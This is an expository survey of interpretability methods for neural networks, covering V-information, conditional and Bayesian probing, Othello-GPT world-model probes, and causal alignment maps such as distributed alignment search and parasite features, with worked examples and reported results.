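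I_V(R→T) = I(T;R) − (the smallest KL of any predictor in V)

In the noun–verb example, the mutual information was 0.531 bits. If V contained only predictors that never give a tag a probability above 0.7, the V-information would be 0.363 bits.

This KL term is an error when researchers estimate mutual information, but it is part of what V-information measures because it comes from the reader's limits. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls it the V-entropy gap and uses it to separate the excess bits a compression model uses from the bits the data require.

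Training on finite data adds a further error, and Xu and colleagues prove a bound on this error that holds with high probability. One term of the bound grows with the complexity of V, and another shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. V-information is therefore easier to estimate reliably when V is a simple family.

V-information can't be negative, because the reader can ignore the input, but its value for a single example can be. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which treats a machine as the reader, defines this *pointwise* version. In the noun–verb example, a noun with R = a takes 0.15 bits to encode instead of 1, a gain of 0.85. A verb with R = a takes 3.32 bits, a loss of 2.32. Nine tokens in ten have the gain and one has the loss, so the average is again 0.531 bits.

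### How computation creates usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference from mutual information with encrypted text. Under the RSA scheme, anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, and anyone with unlimited computing power can decrypt it. The plain and encrypted texts therefore have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. But ordinary language-processing functions can predict the topic from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted text. If X is the encrypted text, t is decryption and Y is the topic,

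I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0

Decrypting X gives a limited reader new usable information, but the data processing inequality implies that it cannot increase mutual information. Mutual information assumes a reader who can use any function of X, including one that decrypts X and then makes a prediction. That function is not in V, the family of predictors available to the limited reader, so this reader benefits from having X decrypted first.

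A purely linear layer can't increase the information a linear probe can use, because a linear map followed by a linear probe is just another linear probe. Any increase has to come from the network's non-linear steps.

V-information can therefore differ between a trained and an untrained network even if both give every sentence a unique vector. Hewitt and colleagues point out that giving each sentence its own integer preserves as much mutual information as BERT does, although BERT's vectors are far more useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

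### The exclusive-or of two bits

Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let the label y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A linear reader computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts y = 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

As the earlier comparison of linear probes and MLPs showed, the two cases where y is 1 have the same total score as the two where y is 0, so both pairs have the same average score, m. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, the average loss in each pair is at least the loss at m. Over all four cases, the reader's cross-entropy is at least

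½ log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ½ log₂(1 + eᵐ)

This is 1 bit when m is 0 and more for any other m. The reader also has 1 bit of uncertainty without seeing the bits, so the usable information is zero.

If the representation also contains the product ab, the reader can use the score k(a + b − 2ab − ½), because y = a + b − 2ab. This score is k/2 when y is 1 and −k/2 when y is 0. The cross-entropy is then log₂(1 + e^(−k/2)), which is 0.0097 bits when k is 10 and approaches zero as k grows. The usable information is now 1 bit, although an unlimited reader could have computed the product from a and b.

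| Reader | Bits usable from a and b | Bits usable from a, b and ab |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 |
| Quadratic, or an MLP with two hidden units | 1 | 1 |
| Unlimited (mutual information) | 1 | 1 |

Lee and Kondor ran a version of this test. They embedded two bits in a 64-dimensional space and used probes to predict whether the bits matched. A linear probe scored 50.1%, which is chance, and a quadratic probe scored 100%.

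A researcher who reports 0 bits and one who reports 1 bit can both be right, because they measured what different readers can use. The answer depends on the probe family, just as whether a substance is liquid depends on its temperature. On this view, a difference between the results of a linear probe and an MLP reflects the form of the information rather than a fault in either probe.

V-information makes the question precise, but it measures the combined result of the network and the reader. An MLP that gets 1 bit from a and b has computed their exclusive-or itself. Like mutual information, V-information can be high for labels the network never learned, such as Hewitt and Liang's random labels, most of which a linear probe could predict. Separating the network's contribution from the reader's still requires a control or a restriction on the reader.

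### Conditional probing

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from a layer's score, but this can hide what the layer adds. Suppose four labels are equally common: singular noun, plural noun, singular verb and plural verb. The baseline reveals only whether the word is a noun or a verb, and the layer reveals only whether it is singular or plural. Each provides 1 bit about the label, so subtraction gives zero, even though the baseline lacks the bit that the layer provides.

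*Conditional probing*, the method Hewitt and colleagues used to compare ELMo's layers, avoids this problem by giving the baseline B to both probes and the layer's vector R to only one. If both probes have the lowest cross-entropy their family allows, the difference between them is the conditional V-information:

I_V(R→T|B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

In the example, the two probes extract 2 bits and 1 bit, so the layer gets credit for 1 bit.

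With linear probes and the context-free word vector as the baseline, this method narrowed the lead of ELMo's first layer in part-of-speech information. It also showed that RoBERTa's later layers lose only the part-of-speech information that the word vectors already contain. For grammatical dependency labels, the lead of ELMo's first layer shrank from 0.18 bits to 0.13. It hardly changed for named entities or sentiment.

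These results depend on using a linear reader. Suppose the baseline is a and b, the layer contains only ab, and the label is the exclusive-or of a and b. The layer's conditional V-information is then 1 bit, but its conditional *mutual* information is zero, because the baseline determines ab. Conditional probing therefore measures both the new information a layer adds and the old information it makes usable. Some of the part-of-speech information it found on ELMo's second layer may be information about the word itself that a linear probe could not read from the context-free vector. Repeating the comparison with an MLP would help to show how much.

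*When Does Text Inform?* (2026) applies the same method to forecasting. With a linear predictor and squared error, V-information corresponds to R², the share of variance explained. The paper fits regularised linear regressions to a time series with and without accompanying text, and takes the increase in R² as the text's contribution. It notes that the result depends on how the text is represented.

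### Information for a reader who is still learning

V-information assumes that the reader has found the best predictor in V, however many examples that would take. Pimentel and Cotterell wanted a measure that depends on the examples a reader has seen. Their reader is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior over possible weights and updates it on a dataset d of N labelled examples. The *Bayesian mutual information* is

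I_θ(R→T|d) = H_θ(T|d) − H_θ(T|R,d)

Each term is the cross-entropy of the agent's current predictions under the true distribution. The agent predicts without R in the first term and with R in the second.

In the noun–verb example, the usable information changes as the agent sees more data. Suppose the agent estimates each probability as (count + 1)/(total + 2), separately for R = a, for R = b and for all words together. Before it sees any data, every estimate is ½ and the information is zero. If its first example is a noun with R = a, its estimate for nouns rises to ⅔, both overall and when R is a, and the information becomes 1.085 − 0.842 = 0.24 bits. If its first example is an untypical one, a verb with R = a, the information is −0.16 bits, and the agent would predict better by ignoring R. With more examples, the value approaches 0.531 bits.

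Data can therefore add information, and a representation can worsen the predictions of a reader who has drawn wrong conclusions from the data. As the dataset grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the reader's prior allows the true probabilities. Otherwise, it approaches V-information, where V is the set of predictors the prior allows. Codelength, by contrast, keeps growing with the dataset.

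Pimentel and Cotterell plotted this quantity for tagging and dependency labelling in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish, using datasets that ranged from one example to the whole corpus. With few examples, the vectors from BERT and similar models gave negative information about dependency labels, while fastText vectors were already helpful. For tagging, fixed random word vectors at first gave much less information than fastText vectors but slowly caught up as the datasets grew, most clearly in English. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so the theory predicts that they will reach the same limit at different speeds.

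They conclude that tagging is hard enough for probing if researchers look at small datasets, whereas *Pareto Probing* argues for harder tasks. They also call it arbitrary to study only linearly encoded information. But their own measure requires choosing a prior and a type of predictor, and they chose a broad Gaussian prior and MLPs of varying size, including linear ones. Computing the full Bayesian average was impractical, so they used the single most probable set of weights. Each point on their curves is therefore the score of an ordinary regularised probe trained on N examples.

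### The Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied a case where the choice of reader seemed to decide the result. They trained an eight-layer transformer on move lists from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. The network never saw a board and only had to predict legal moves, yet its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

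Probes then classified each square as black, white or empty from the network's vectors. The best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4% on the trained network and 26.7% on an untrained copy. For the best MLP, the rates were 1.7% and 25.4%. Switching to the MLP therefore reduced the error rate by 18.7 percentage points on the trained network but only 1.3 on the untrained one. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

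This conclusion changed when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Labels | First layer probed | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
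| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for the new labels and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer network.

The old labels had turned the task into an exclusive-or. Let p be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is, and let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 otherwise. The disc is black when pm is 1 and white when pm is −1. An MLP can compute this product, but a linear probe can't. Nanda first reported the finding in the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, where he speculates that the MLP computed the product. He also found that a linear probe trained only on positions with the same player to move recovered the colours almost perfectly. In those positions p never changes, so colour and ownership are the same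 up to a sign.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right on about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of squares, close to what linear probes achieved with the old labels.

The new labels matter to a linear probe because their relation to the old ones changes from move to move. Renaming black and white as 1 and 2 would make no difference. For a reader who has the move number, the two sets of labels contain the same information, but a linear reader can use one far more easily than the other. A linear probe's failure and an MLP's success are therefore equally weak evidence that a network encodes something non-linearly, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels.

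With enough relabelling, a researcher could make almost anything linearly readable. Here, though, the new labels followed one simple rule for all 64 squares, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested whether the network used the directions their probe had found. They added these directions to the network's vectors to change the owner of a disc, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Errors averaged 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the change and 0.12 with the earlier team's more complicated edits based on the MLP probe. Since both probes could steer the network, successful steering with the MLP had not shown that the underlying code was non-linear.

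### How to justify the choice of reader

V-information depends on the choice of V, the family of probes allowed, but its definition doesn't specify how to choose one. Hewitt and colleagues accept this. They treat V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, say that researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory, and don't claim that any family is correct. A critic can reply that this only turns the old dispute between simple and complex probes into a dispute about which V to choose. If a researcher tries several families and reports the one with the most striking result, they haven't tested a hypothesis.

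One way to justify the choice of V is to base it on what the rest of the network can compute. Pimentel and colleagues did this in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* with a probe that has the form of an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words. An attention head gives each word a set of weights over the other words. The probe treats these weights as scores for the word's possible grammatical heads, multiplies them to score a whole dependency tree, and divides by the total score of all possible trees.

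An English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The attention probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but it could not extract most of the information from an untrained transformer. A more restricted probe, similar to those in earlier work on syntax, extracted only 23 bits. The attention probe was the better choice for measuring what an attention head could extract, because the other probe was too restricted.

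The 28.0 bits measure only what a head *could* extract. When the researchers replaced the trained probe with BERT's own attention heads, none produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. Several heads may extract the trees together, or the network may not use the trees at all. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes the same point with two systems that have 1 bit of V-information for the same family. One makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time, which is possible because V-information describes the best predictor in the family, not the one in use.

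It is also unclear how much of the network should count as the reader. A single attention head is a reader with limited power. All the later layers together, if their weights are free to vary, might be powerful enough to bring back the lossless-encoding problem. If their trained weights are fixed, they form a single function, which predicts words rather than trees. Treating a single component as the reader is a reasonable compromise, but the network's design does not require it.

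Linear probes have a looser justification of the same kind, since a later layer can probably read easily whatever a linear probe can decode. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this a decent heuristic but note that some neuroscientists think arbitrary linear maps are too permissive, while others think they are too restrictive. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences are a clear counterexample to relying on linearity, because they store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's magnitude.

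Lee and Kondor tried to derive V from mathematics instead. They require that a probe family offer the same predictions after any invertible linear map and shift of the vectors, and that the probe's scores form a finite-dimensional space, which keeps the probe shallow. They prove that the only non-trivial families of scores meeting both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1 and quadratic probes degree 2.

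The symmetry argument rules out many families but doesn't determine which degree to use, and the degree affects what a probe can detect. For example, whether a subject and verb agree in number depends on the product of their number features. On three Pythia models, a linear combination of simpler probes' scores detected agreement with an AUROC of 0.73–0.76, while a restricted quadratic combination reached 0.90–0.96. As with the exclusive-or, the quadratic probe may have computed the agreement itself. The argument is also exact only at the final layer, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may need other families.

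The choice of V is easiest to defend when V describes a real user of the representation. An engineer who plans to put a linear classifier on a network's vectors should measure linearly usable information, however the network itself uses them. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call the need to choose V a "crucial design freedom" for this reason. They compared pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers by how well a map could reconstruct one layer's vectors from the other's. In every comparison, the layers appeared more alike when the map could rescale vectors as well as rotate them, and still more alike when it could be any linear map with a shift. Two representations that differ for one user can therefore be nearly identical for another.

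That answer suits engineering better than it suits the original question about probes, because a user's abilities don't show what the network has learned. A reader modelled on part of the network is better for that question, provided that researchers treat its score as a limit on what that part could use. Geiger and colleagues suggest another test: whether an interpretation predicts the system's behaviour on new inputs. They argue that an interpretation is unlikely to do this if it reads the system in a way foreign to how the system works.

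## The same problem in causal alignment maps

The measures described so far concern what a probe or another reader can extract from a network's representations, but the network itself may never use that information. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this by imagining a language model with one added neuron. The neuron is −1 when a sentence has a masculine subject and +1 when it has a feminine one, and it has no outgoing connections. A linear probe could read the subject's gender from it without error, and the codelength would be short. Yet the model would write the same text as before, because no later layer receives the neuron's value.

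To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it and see whether the network's behaviour changes, as Pagani and colleagues did with their forecasting model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues named this approach *amnesic probing* in 2021. Sutter, Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. They had found a plane (a two-dimensional part of the vector space) in layer 20 that separated sums that carry a one, such as 27 + 64, from sums that do not, such as 18 + 11. When they set every vector's coordinates in this plane to zero, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points.

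The model evidently relies little on this plane, although the carry can be read from it. The model may still use carries when it adds. Its vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so other directions may also encode the carry, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that language models can compensate for damaged parts.

Removing a property shows only whether behaviour gets worse. A stricter test replaces the property's value with a different one and checks whether the output changes as a specific algorithm predicts.

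### Interchange interventions on a small algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a detailed system, such as a network, carries out a simpler algorithm. A common example is the hierarchical equality task. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to decide whether the pairs are alike in the sense that both match or both differ. For inputs x₁ to x₄, one algorithm computes two intermediate variables:

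- B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if x₃ = x₄ and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is yes if B₁ = B₂ and no otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network for this task. A simplified version, for inputs that are 0 or 1, has four hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Its output is |u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄|, where 0 means yes and 1 means no. The units u₁ and u₂ are both 0 when the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 when it doesn't, so they correspond to B₁. Likewise, u₃ and u₄ correspond to B₂.

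An *interchange intervention* tests this correspondence. The researcher runs the network on a *base* input, replaces some of its units with the values they have for a *source* input, and lets the network finish. The researcher then makes the same replacement in the algorithm. In the table, the base input is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the source input is (1, 0, 0, 1).

| | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
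| Base input | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1: yes | Units 0, 0, 0, 0: yes |
| Source input | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0: yes | Units 1, 0, 0, 1: yes |
| Base input with B₁ from the source | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1: no | Units 1, 0, 0, 0: no |

Both inputs normally give yes, but the algorithm gives no for the combination, and so does the network. If their outputs match for every base, source and variable, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. The inert gender neuron alone would fail this test, because replacing its value doesn't change the network's output.

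### Learning the alignment map

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Let p = u₁ + u₂ and q = u₃ + u₄, and suppose a network stores two mixtures of them instead:

s = (p + q)/√2 and t = (q − p)/√2

The output now depends only on t, which is 0 when p and q are equal. In the example, the base has s = 0 and t = 0, while the source has s = √2 and t = 0. Replacing either neuron with its source value leaves t at 0, so the network outputs yes when the algorithm predicts no. But rotating the two coordinates by 45 degrees recovers p and q, and replacing p alone before rotating back gives the right result.

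An *alignment map* is an invertible function that translates a hidden state into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns a rotation to use as the map. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) summarises the method, it rotates the base and source states, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, and rotates back before the network continues. Researchers train the rotation as follows:

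1. They freeze the network, choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. They draw base and source inputs and work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap.
3. They make the corresponding swap in the network.
4. They adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the network's output match the algorithm's answer.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of test swaps for which the two answers match. Geiger and colleagues report that the DAS paper found no match between the equality algorithm and sets of neurons in a trained network, but did find one after a rotation.

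In the last training step, the map learns from many correct answers, as a probe does, so the map itself may learn to compute part of the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. A circuit for the equality task computes two values, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂, and D₂ is the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. One possible map sets B₁ to D₁, and B₂ to 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. This map is invertible and gives the correct value of B₂ for every input.

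Suppose D₁ and D₂ are both 1, so B₁ and B₂ are too. A researcher changes B₁ to 0 and keeps B₂ at 1. Translating back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0, and the circuit outputs no, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also matches the algorithm. But the comparison of B₁ with B₂ happens in the map, which writes the answer into D₂ when it translates back. The circuit only copies that answer.

A rotation could not do this, because testing whether two bits are equal is as non-linear as computing their exclusive-or. The family of allowed maps therefore matters for the same reason that the choice of probe does.

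### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues tested this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) by repeating DAS with three families of map. The simplest used individual neurons, the second used rotations, and the third used reversible neural networks, which are non-linear but allow every step to be undone.

The first task was hierarchical equality, where each of the four inputs was a list of four random numbers. The network was an MLP with three hidden layers of 16 units, and it was over 99% accurate. With rotations, the intervention accuracy for the algorithm above fell considerably in the third layer. A researcher might have concluded that the network computes the two equalities early and then discards them. But with the non-linear maps, intervention accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also exceeded 80% intervention accuracy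 on networks with random weights.

In a second experiment, Sutter and colleagues used networks whose algorithms they knew. Let a, b and c each state that a particular pair of inputs is equal. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. They trained one network to store the first formula's intermediate values in specific neurons of its second layer, and another to do the same with the second formula's values.

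With single neurons or rotations, each network matched its own formula perfectly at that layer, while the first network matched the wrong formula on about 75% of swaps and the second on about 65%. With non-linear maps, both networks matched both formulas almost perfectly. This is the clearest evidence that an expressive map can hide a real difference, because the researchers had built the difference into the networks. It is weaker evidence in favour of rotations, because the training had put the variables in separate neurons, where a rotation was bound to find them.

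In the third task, language models complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be *Juana*. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm then picks the other name. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on a million swaps in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

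Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, though less accurately with the two smallest. The alignment was perfect on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers reached nearly perfect intervention accuracy from the start of training onward.

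The score for rotations, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that a rotation can also learn some of the task. Rotations have many parameters with which to do this. Choosing which half of a 1,024-dimensional space to swap involves 512 × 512 = 262,144 free parameters, compared with 46,125 in the linear tagging probe for ELMo.

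A low score is also ambiguous. For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm whose only variable is a copy of the first input, and every family of maps scored about 50%. The network had apparently not lost the first input, since 1.28 million inputs all produced different hidden states. When they trained the non-linear map on 1,000 swaps, it fitted over 99% of them, but with the full training set of 1.28 million it fitted at most 55%. They conclude that the map was probably too small for the complicated function it had to learn. They also found no alignment for one of five retrained copies of the largest Pythia model, although that copy could do the task, and they suspect that they had trained the map poorly.

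### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter and colleagues also proved that a perfect alignment always exists under five assumptions. For any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, some invertible map makes every interchange intervention turn out as the algorithm predicts, as long as the swapped values come from actual inputs. The first assumption is that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are. Different inputs must also produce different hidden states in every layer, and in each layer, every possible answer must be reachable from some hidden state. The network must have room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. Finally, the network must solve the task.

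The theorem closely resembles the lossless-encoding argument about probes.

| | Probe | Alignment map |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct states | Each input has its own vector | Each input has its own hidden state in every layer |
| Unrestricted functions | The probe can recover the input and compute its label | The map can turn any swapped state into one that produces the desired answer |
| Other demands on the network | None | It solves the task, has room for the variables, and can produce every answer from every layer |
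| Guaranteed result | Perfect accuracy on any property that the input determines | Perfect intervention accuracy for any algorithm that solves the task |

The first premise also underlies the result that trained and untrained networks contain equal information. Both arguments show only that a suitable function exists, not that anyone could learn it from data.

The experiments add to the theorem by showing that gradient descent can find maps that succeed on swaps outside the training set. They also cover a case the theorem excludes, since it assumes that the network solves the task and the untrained Pythia models did not. The theorem needs this assumption because when an input exchanges values with itself, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its ordinary answer, which must then be correct. With a different source, an expressive map can supply the right answer even if the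 network would have got it wrong. An intervention accuracy well above the network's ordinary accuracy therefore suggests that the map is doing the task.

Unlike a probe, which produces its own output, an alignment map has to work through the rest of the network. The enciphered text from the lossless-encoding argument could support a perfect probe, but it has no later layers and produces no behaviour on which to test an alignment map. A successful alignment shows at least that altering the hidden states has the effect on the network's output that the algorithm predicts.

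Geiger and colleagues think this is enough for a minimal sense of implementation. They relate the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also have the right causal structure. The theorem shows that this requirement rules out little if every map is allowed. Geiger and colleagues accept this result, because a researcher can learn how to control the network from even a contrived map. But they deny that every implementation in this sense explains what the network does.

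Most researchers want to learn from the method whether the network computes the variable and relies on it when nobody intervenes. Control over the output does not establish this. In the circuit that copies D₂, the map gives perfect control over the output through a variable the circuit never uses.

### Control tasks for DAS

Several remedies from the probing debate carry over to alignment maps. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted control tasks. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks made of paired sentences. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with *is*, and "The authors near the senators" with *are*. They looked for a single direction in the hidden state that controls this choice. If a is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the intervention is

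new state = h_base + (a·h_source − a·h_base)a

This moves the base state along a until it has the source's value there, and leaves every other direction alone. They measured the effect as

log [p(is)/p(are) before × p(are)/p(is) after]

If the model gives *is* a probability of 0.8 and *are* 0.1 before the intervention, and these probabilities are swapped afterwards, the effect is log(8 × 8), or 4.16 with natural logarithms. An intervention that does nothing has an effect of 0.

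DAS found the direction by training on the model's output, which the other methods did not use. One of them used the weights of a linear probe as the direction, and another used the difference between the average vectors of the two kinds of sentence.

The control task keeps the sentences but replaces the two correct continuations with unrelated words. In a task about gender, DAS had to make the model output *dog* where the correct word was *he*, and *give* where it was *she*. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. The table shows the effect and then the selectivity, averaged over all tasks.

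| Pythia model | DAS | Linear probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 / 1.84 | 1.16 / 1.38 | 1.04 / 1.24 |
| 160M | 7.93 / 2.93 | 3.13 / 3.27 | 2.23 / 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 / 3.34 | 3.66 / 4.24 | 3.17 / 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 / 2.48 | 3.42 / 3.79 | 2.91 / 2.85 |

In the billion-parameter model, DAS had nearly three times the effect of the probe but was less selective. The probe was more selective than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's output during training.

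The numbers support that conclusion, but they don't show that the probe finds more faithful directions. Changing *he* and *she* to *dog* and *give* leaves the two groups of sentences the same, so the probe and the difference in means each give the same direction on both tasks. These methods had no opportunity to learn the arbitrary words, so their selectivity is bound to be close to their effect, and the control task doesn't measure their expressivity.

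This control also differs from Hewitt and Liang's, which gives each word type its own random label. Arora and colleagues could not copy that design exactly because the labels in their tasks already depend on the input words. Their control keeps the real distinction between the two kinds of sentence and makes only its link to the output arbitrary, so DAS does not have to memorise individual words. A high control score therefore shows that DAS can connect a distinction the model represents to an output the model would never connect it with.

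### Untrained networks, new names and simpler maps

An untrained network is a useful baseline for alignment maps, as it is for probes. With the non-linear maps, untrained Pythia models already had perfect scores on the mango task, so a perfect score on a trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. With rotations, the trained model scored much higher than untrained ones. But Arora and colleagues found that even a single direction learned with DAS had some effect at every stage of training they examined, including the very start, when the network was untrained.

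Tests with new names distinguished the trained and untrained networks better. In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues then repeated it on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using different names for training and testing. The non-linear maps still aligned perfectly with the trained model but failed on the untrained one. Rotations also did reasonably well on the trained model. The paper's discussion describes the failure as general, but the maps failed only on the untrained model.

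The maps for the untrained network had probably learned something about individual names, much as a probe can learn a list of words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra similarly found that, for probes, removing repeated test items widened the gap between trained and random networks.

Testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal whether a map has learned the task itself. In the experiment with two logical formulas, the test inputs were freshly drawn random numbers, yet the non-linear maps still matched both formulas to both networks. Testing with different names exposed a map that depended on particular names, but a map that computes a general rule could pass the same test.

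Researchers could also penalize a map's complexity. In the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map reached perfect accuracy throughout training, whereas maps with one or two layers did so only later. A plot of accuracy against map complexity would therefore distinguish the trained network from the untrained one, even though both reach 100% with the largest map.

But this brings back the question of how to measure complexity. Sutter and colleagues could vary the number of layers in the map, their size, and the number of coordinates the map swaps, and these measures may rank maps differently. Codelength would combine them into one number, but it requires a prior over maps. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to balance complexity and accuracy. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network encodes the variable linearly, and examining the trade-off otherwise.

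### Spurious pathways in linear maps

Restricting maps to linear functions rules out the map that computed B₂ in the circuit example, but not every misleading alignment. *Parasite Features* shows how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a hidden state, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. The paper calls the result a *parasite feature*.

Return to the language model with the gender neuron, and let g be that neuron's value. Let n be a coordinate that determines the verb, so that the model writes a singular verb when n is negative and a plural one when it is positive. All the sentences have singular subjects, so n is −1 in each of them. Now consider the linear map

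z = g + n/2, w = g

with the inverse g = w, n = 2(z − w). Swapping z between a masculine and a feminine sentence has these effects:

| Base | Source | z and w after the swap | n after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Feminine | 0.5 and −1 | 3 | Plural |
| Feminine | Masculine | −1.5 and 1 | −5 | Singular |

Both results fit the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The model doesn't follow this rule, but the results fit it because the map reads the gender from g and uses it to change n.

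The error in this example is easy to catch. A swap between two feminine sentences leaves n at −1, so the verb stays singular although the rule requires a plural. Checking the model's ordinary answers would also expose it. Neither check works when the model already gives the answers that the proposed algorithm predicts, and these cases are the most likely to mislead researchers.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under fairly mild conditions. The hidden states must form two groups along one direction, the groups must be far enough apart relative to the spread within them, and a second direction must reliably control the output. The two directions can even be at right angles. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

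They tested this with a map only slightly more expressive than a rotation. It rotates the whole hidden state, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The researcher then swaps the first coordinate. On Pythia 1B, this made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Pure rotations had a weaker effect.

The second task was addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Under a hypothesis from a published benchmark for interpretability methods, the model computes a carry and adds it to the tens digit. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more expressive map seemed to find it.

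To see how the map worked, the researchers moved hidden states to many points in the plane formed by the first two coordinates and recorded the output. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, each group of sentences already lay in the region that produced its verb form. The removal experiment used the same plane and showed that addition hardly depended on it. In an appendix, the researchers also used the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

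Together, these results are good evidence that the map had not found the model's own carry variable. The model may still have such a variable but encode it non-linearly. The argument also depends on what counts as two unrelated directions, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define. A carry and the tens digit are related in arithmetic, unlike gender and verb number in English grammar, so for addition the argument has to rest on the geometry and the removal experiment.

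Makelov and colleagues had already shown a similar problem in 2024, in which an intervention combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction with no downstream effect does not by itself make an intervention unfaithful. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat this problem as a special case of parasite features. In their own examples, the direction that controls the output may be active in ordinary use, so checking for unusual hidden states might not reveal the problem.

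Parasite features could also explain the control scores in *CausalGym*. To make a gendered sentence end in *dog* or *give*, DAS needs one direction that distinguishes the sentences and another that changes the probabilities of the two words. A control task with arbitrary outputs therefore tests directly for this kind of shortcut.

### Whether linear maps are justified

The remaining argument for linear maps is that networks encode variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter's teams are more doubtful in both of their papers and point to growing evidence of non-linear encoding.

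Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. No single direction can represent a circle, but a rotation can isolate the plane that contains it. Such findings count against looking for one direction at a time, as *CausalGym* does, more than against using rotations with several coordinates.

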